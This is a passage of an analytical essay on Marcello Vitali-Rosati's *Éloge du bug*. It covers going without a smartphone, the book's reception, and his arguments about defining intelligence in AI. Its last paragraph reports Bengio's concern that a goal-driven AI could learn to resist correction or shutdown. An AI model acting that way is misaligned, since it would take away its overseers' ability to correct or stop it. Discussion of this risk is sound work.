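Vitali-Rosati has tried to reduce his own dependence. The book's first sentence, as Debouy quotes it, is "I don't have a smartphone." He discussed living without one on the Canadian programme *Pénélope* with two other guests. According to the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities' *Living without a smartphone*, a museum technician said she preferred spontaneous encounters and had found love through exchanged glances on public transport, and a childcare manager keeps a landline for her peace of mind. Only Vitali-Rosati gave a political reason, which was that he objected to technology giants imposing their applications on people. The guests also described absurd difficulties in proving who they were to a bank or getting into an event.

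Toronto Life's *Save me from my screen* describes a journalist who tried the same thing in Toronto and lasted thirty-six hours. He put his iPhone in a drawer on 1 May 2024 but had to take it out again because the hockey arena accepted tickets only on a smartphone. Later in the month he needed it to order an Uber, rent a bicycle and set up some loudspeakers. He also moved Instagram and WhatsApp to his laptop, but Meta owns both, so this made him no less dependent on the company.

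Vitali-Rosati chose his difficulties and has the skill to get round some of them, but others have had no such choice. Brunel (2026), in *Peut-on vivre sans smartphone ?*, a leaflet written with older residents of Forest in Brussels, imagines a country called "Numérie" where every service goes online regardless of whether people can use it. The residents' advice is modest: fewer applications, or a phone without any, plus a paper diary and a watch.

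This suggests that one person's refusal changes little, since the bank keeps its app and the person without a phone has to queue. Attac goes further, arguing that avoidance achieves nothing when more than four billion people use smartphones, so anyone who wants to change the world should learn how digital culture works. Vitali-Rosati already does much of what Attac asks, since he builds software and teaches people to use it, and refusing one device is not the same as avoiding computers. He also partly addresses the problem of scale. His garden is collective, and his essay on screens blames companies and institutions, not individual teachers, for buying Zoom without asking what it was for. A university with forty thousand students can support a different video program in a way that no single lecturer can.

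Some problems are too big for even a university to solve. BETA's *Wikipedia versus GAFAM* (2025), an economics laboratory's notice of an interview with its researcher Jérôme Hergueux, describes the encyclopedia as a successful model of collaboration that public authorities need to recognise to protect it from the GAFAM companies and authoritarian governments. Epicurus is a poor guide to such problems because he advised his followers to keep out of politics. Laws can also create the variety that Vitali-Rosati wants. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, for instance, obliges WhatsApp to let rival messaging services connect to it on request, so that people can leave without losing touch with everyone who stays.

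He could welcome such laws, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can be free without understanding their tools. If a law required banks to let customers identify themselves without an app, he and the residents of Forest would immediately depend less on Apple and Google. The people drafting the law would need to know how the app worked, but he and the residents would not.

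## How was the book received, and what has its author said about AI since?

Most of the public response to *Éloge du bug* consists of conversations with its author. Journalists interviewed Vitali-Rosati, and a bookshop, a law chair and several research groups invited him to speak. The only independent assessment among the responses is Debouy's three-page review, which mostly summarises the book.

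### Interviews, talks and one review

Vitali-Rosati gave one of his first interviews about the book to UdeMNouvelles, the news site of his employer, the Université de Montréal. Nine days after the book appeared, he told Virginie Soffer why he had written it, according to *Publication of an interview with Marcello Vitali-Rosati on UdeMNouvelles* (2024), from the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities. Sophie Kloetzli also interviewed him for *Usbek & Rica*, which has readers outside the university. The laboratory's announcement of that interview quoted a description of the book as "a stimulating essay that juggles Socrates, GAFAM, and the Linux community". He explained why a bug is desirable on the French station RFI, 24 minutes into an episode of *Autour de la question*, according to the laboratory's *Interview with Marcello Vitali-Rosati on Autour de la question*. In September 2024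 he presented the book to Bruno Guglielminetti in the *Interview with Marcello Vitali-Rosati on the Mon Carnet podcast* (2024).

The talks were mostly for specialists. An exception was an evening with Peppe Cavallari at a Paris bookshop in June 2024, which the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities advertised in *Discussion on "L'Éloge du bug" by Marcello Vitali-Rosati* (2024). According to the laboratory, Vitali-Rosati was to discuss the book with Nicolas Sauret in November for the Notebook Working Group. The group studies people who write in computational notebooks, documents that combine text with code and its results, so its members probably already accepted that tools shape writing. In April 2025, he was introduced as the book's author at MSH Mondes' seminar *Écriture et bidouillage*, where he spoke on tinkering with file formats.

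Lawyers also took an interest. In February 2025 the Wilson Chair, which studies technology law at Vitali-Rosati's university, invited him and Ollivier Dyens of McGill University to discuss the "naturalization of techniques", the process by which a technology comes to seem self-evident. The topics in the laboratory's *Éloge du Bug* include regulation and the legal problems that simple, functional products raise, neither of which Debouy mentions in her account of the book.

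All this shows that people in several fields found the subject interesting, but it is weak evidence that they accept the argument, because interviewers and hosts mainly let an author explain it. Vitali-Rosati's laboratory also publicised nearly all of these events, and it has little reason to advertise a hostile review of its director's book. *Parutions récentes*, an academic journal's list of new books, only reprinted the publisher's summary.

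Debouy calls the essay provocative and stimulating, and goes through it chapter by chapter without disputing any of its claims. She doesn't ask whether people really investigate when a tool fails, or who has time to. Her one objection is to the French edition's inclusive writing, which typically puts dots inside words, as in "étudiant·e·s", to cover both female and male students where standard grammar uses the masculine "étudiants". Debouy finds this ugly and says it makes the book rather tedious to read. She regrets that the publisher ignored the Académie française and a government circular, although the circular applies only to texts in the state's official gazette.

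The dot is a bug by the book's definition, because it interrupts reading and draws attention to the tool, in this case written French and its rule that the masculine covers everyone. Debouy praises failures that make people stop and think, but complains that this one slowed her down. Her complaint is still reasonable, because the dot may make a reader think about grammar at first but probably no longer does by its two-hundredth appearance.

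### Strawberries and cream

Debouy does not mention AI in her summary, though the book came out eighteen months after ChatGPT. Vitali-Rosati was already working on the subject. In the abstract of a lecture, *From Artificial Intelligence to Intelligence Definition Models* (2023), he proposed using algorithms to define what we mean by "human" instead of handing them human tasks. He also wrote a chapter on ending the opposition between human and machine for a collection that the laboratory announced in *Book launch* (2024).

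He developed the idea at length three weeks before the book appeared. Vitali-Rosati (2024), in *De l'intelligence artificielle aux modèles de définition de l'intelligence*, an article in the journal he directs, starts from a misquotation. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler later explained that he had really said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." In Hofstadter's version, engineers chase a fixed human standard. In Tesler's, people move the standard whenever a machine reaches it. Once a program can play chess, they decide that intelligence is really about language, and once a program can talk, they decide it is about feelings. (Tesler helped to invent cut, copy and paste and campaigned for software that was easy to use, so he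 is an unlikely ally for the author of *Éloge du bug*.)

Alan Turing had noticed the habit in 1950. He listed things people said no machine would ever do, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream, and suggested they were generalising from the machines they had seen. Vitali-Rosati adds that people rarely define the missing ability well enough for anyone to check whether a machine has it.

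He returned to Turing's list for a webinar in a 2024–2025 series. In the abstract, *AI Webinar with Marcello Vitali-Rosati*, he describes two reactions to chatbots, often in the same person. People are speechless when a chatbot answers their questions, then insist that it will never do something else. The first reaction is close to Aladdin's wonder at the genie. The second is contempt, which the book's account of bugs doesn't allow for. If a chatbot invents a novel by Proust and a user takes the mistake as proof of human superiority, the user has noticed the failure but learned nothing about the program.

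Vitali-Rosati gives a better response in his article. A language model is designed to handle language, not to store verified facts, whereas a national library's catalogue is a much simpler program that will list Proust's books correctly. The mistake is therefore evidence about one kind of program, not about machines in general. But a false answer in fluent prose may not interrupt anyone, since only a reader who already knows something about Proust is likely to notice it.

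### Models for defining intelligence

In the article, Vitali-Rosati argues mainly against the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in Chinese symbols, and the man looks them up and sends back the ones the rules prescribe, so the people outside think he understands Chinese. Searle concluded that following rules about symbols is never enough to understand what they mean. Vitali-Rosati replies that Searle describes the rules in detail but never defines meaning, and relies on readers' feeling that they know what understanding is.

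Engineers who build language models need something more exact. Their programs learn which words tend to occur together in a huge body of text, and use those patterns to represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers. The meaning of a word is then its relation to all the other words as people use them, an idea Vitali-Rosati traces to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure.

A mechanism called attention adjusts each vector to its context. To process "mouse" in "click the mouse", the model computes a vector called a query for "mouse" and compares it with another vector, a key, for each word in the phrase. Suppose this gives weights of 0.6 for "click", 0.1 for "the" and 0.3 for "mouse" itself. The model then adds up a third set of vectors, the values, in those proportions:

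new vector for "mouse" = 0.6 × value of "click" + 0.1 × value of "the" + 0.3 × value of "mouse"

Because "click" contributes so much to the result, the model can then treat the mouse as computer equipment rather than an animal.

Vitali-Rosati considers this one good definition of meaning among several possible ones, where "good" means clear, formal and unambiguous. He thinks scholars should study AI systems as "models for defining intelligence", asking what definition of intelligence ChatGPT's makers built into it rather than whether it is intelligent. He describes that definition roughly as the ability to continue any series of words with another that is likely to follow, while giving some words more weight than others and meeting the expectations of a Western public. The definition leaves out truth and rigorous argument, and he compares the result to bar-room talk. When people say that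 ChatGPT performs well, he asks what they are comparing it with, much as he asks what Zoom "works better" for.

The weakness of Vitali-Rosati's proposal is that a definition can be clear and still be wrong. Defining intelligence as height in centimetres would meet all his conditions. His own example of a good definition is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which defines consciousness mathematically, but in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling that theory pseudoscience. Searle could also answer that people recognised water long before chemists defined it. Vitali-Rosati points out that ChatGPT can pass for human in conversation, but only to show that its definition of meaning is precise enough for a machine to apply. He accepts that this doesn't refute Searle, who denies that behaviour proves understanding. So he still needs a way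 to tell whether a definition captures what people mean by a word.

His claim that ChatGPT could not apply formal rules or look up an author's books in a database is also out of date. Chatbots now search the web, query databases, run code and write mathematical proofs that another program checks line by line. Developers also train them on problems with checkable answers, so correctness now has some place in what he would call their definition of intelligence. The answer he gave in 2024 no longer fits these systems, though his question still makes sense for them.

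The question is also harder to answer for a chatbot than for Word. Microsoft's designers chose the white page and could explain why, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers inside a trained language model, and even the model's engineers often can't say why those numbers lead to a particular answer. People did choose the training texts and which answers to reward, and users can learn something about those choices. But much of how the model works would remain unclear even to someone with all the digital literacy the book asks for.

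### Three brothers and three courtesans

Vitali-Rosati's own AI project is much smaller. With four colleagues, he is trying to define literary "variation" precisely enough for a program to find it in the Palatine Anthology, a collection of about four thousand Greek epigrams that his team is editing. Ancient poets often rewrote a predecessor's epigram to show off their skill, and one scholar has counted 120 groups of such variations.

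In a poem by Leonidas of Tarentum, three brothers dedicate their nets to the god Pan. Pigres catches birds, Damis four-footed animals and Cleitor fish. About eight centuries later, Julian the Egyptian told the same story in different words. A program could match these two poems by the brothers' names alone. But a third poem, by Pseudo-Lucian, keeps Leonidas's sentence structure and replaces the brothers with three courtesans, who offer Aphrodite toys from the earnings of their different sexual specialities. None of the names match, but a reader who knows the original sees the parody at once. To find it with a program, a scholar has to state what the two poems have in common and decide whether a parody counts as a variation.

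This is a better setting for learning from failure than most of those in the book. If the program misses the courtesans, the scholars discover something they left out of their definition and can correct it because they wrote it. A user who sees "Ã©dition" on a website usually can't do that. A chatbot could probably sort the epigrams in seconds, but it would give the scholars a list without a definition. Vitali-Rosati was to present the project in April 2026 under the title "From Answers to Models", according to the Research Laboratory on Digital Textualities.

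### Which dangers matter

The laboratory scheduled his lecture "Intelligence is inevitably artificial: misplaced fears and ignored dangers" for 22 November 2024. In the abstract, *Marcello Vitali-Rosati's lecture at the ARCANES seminar* (2024), he says the debate is preoccupied with whether computers threaten humans' place or produce worse results than people do. He argues that the real stakes lie in the political, economic and cultural arrangements that determine how companies industrialise AI. The first half of the title probably reflects his view that people think with texts, formats and tools, which would mean there is no purely natural intelligence for machines to rival. A month before the seminar, he had called his inaugural lecture at the Université de Rouen "It is matter that thinks".

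The abstract doesn't name any arrangements, but low-paid data work is an obvious example. Smart's *Une autre IA est-elle possible* (2025), an analysis by a Belgian cooperative for freelance workers, describes tens of millions of "click workers", preferably in poor countries, who do repetitive tasks for very little pay. Some have to pick out hateful or pornographic material, which can be traumatic. The phrase "artificial intelligence" hides these people much as "the cloud" hides its buildings, so this part of the lecture's argument follows directly from the book's chapter on the rhetoric of immateriality.

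Smart also recommends *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On Artificial Stupidity") by Anne Alombert, a philosopher at Université Paris 8. Vitali-Rosati's laboratory hosted her on 31 March 2026, and the two were to discuss her book in a Montréal bookshop that evening. Her conversations at the laboratory covered the political and social effects of generative AI, and laws and technical tools that could make recommendations on platforms such as YouTube more diverse. More diverse recommendations would fit Vitali-Rosati's wish for several digital worlds, but these methods differ from the one Debouy found in the book. A law on recommendations could help people who have never thought about how YouTube chooses its videos.

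In *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (La Grande Conversation, 2026), Alombert argues that digital technologies have replaced alphabetic writing as the dominant way of recording things, and that this is profoundly changing how people think. On this view, philosophy can no longer take for granted the habits of reading and writing it depends on. Vitali-Rosati also ties thought to its tools, but he is wary of claims of a sudden break. In his 2024 article he denied that recent AI was revolutionary, since neural networks go back at least to the 1960s and some of the mathematics to Carl Friedrich Gauss in the early nineteenth century. This is a fair correction to the advertising, but the age of a technique is a poor guide to its effects. Henry Ford's factories, for example, also combined existing methods, and they still changed how people lived.

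Vitali-Rosati has since discussed these questions with wider audiences. In April 2026, he spoke in Nice at a conference on artificial creativity. Its organisers criticised the mass, uncritical adoption of products from a few technology companies. The laboratory's *International Journalism Festival in Carleton-sur-Mer* lists him in May on a panel about people's relationship with AI, again with Guglielminetti, and in a talk called "How Can We Escape the Algorithmic Game?"

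Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also teaches at the Université de Montréal, holds that losing control of advanced AI is itself a grave danger. A system trained to reach a goal may learn to avoid being corrected or switched off, because either would keep it from the goal, and a capable enough system might succeed. This argument doesn't depend on whether humans or machines are more intelligent, or on machines being conscious, so Vitali-Rosati's objections to ranking humans against machines don't apply to it. Bengio has also repeatedly warned that advanced AI could concentrate power in a few companies or governments, and the two men might agree on many rules for how companies build it. But if Bengio is right, spreading AI among more owners would not remove the danger of losing control, since a university or a cooperative could also build a system it couldn't stop.
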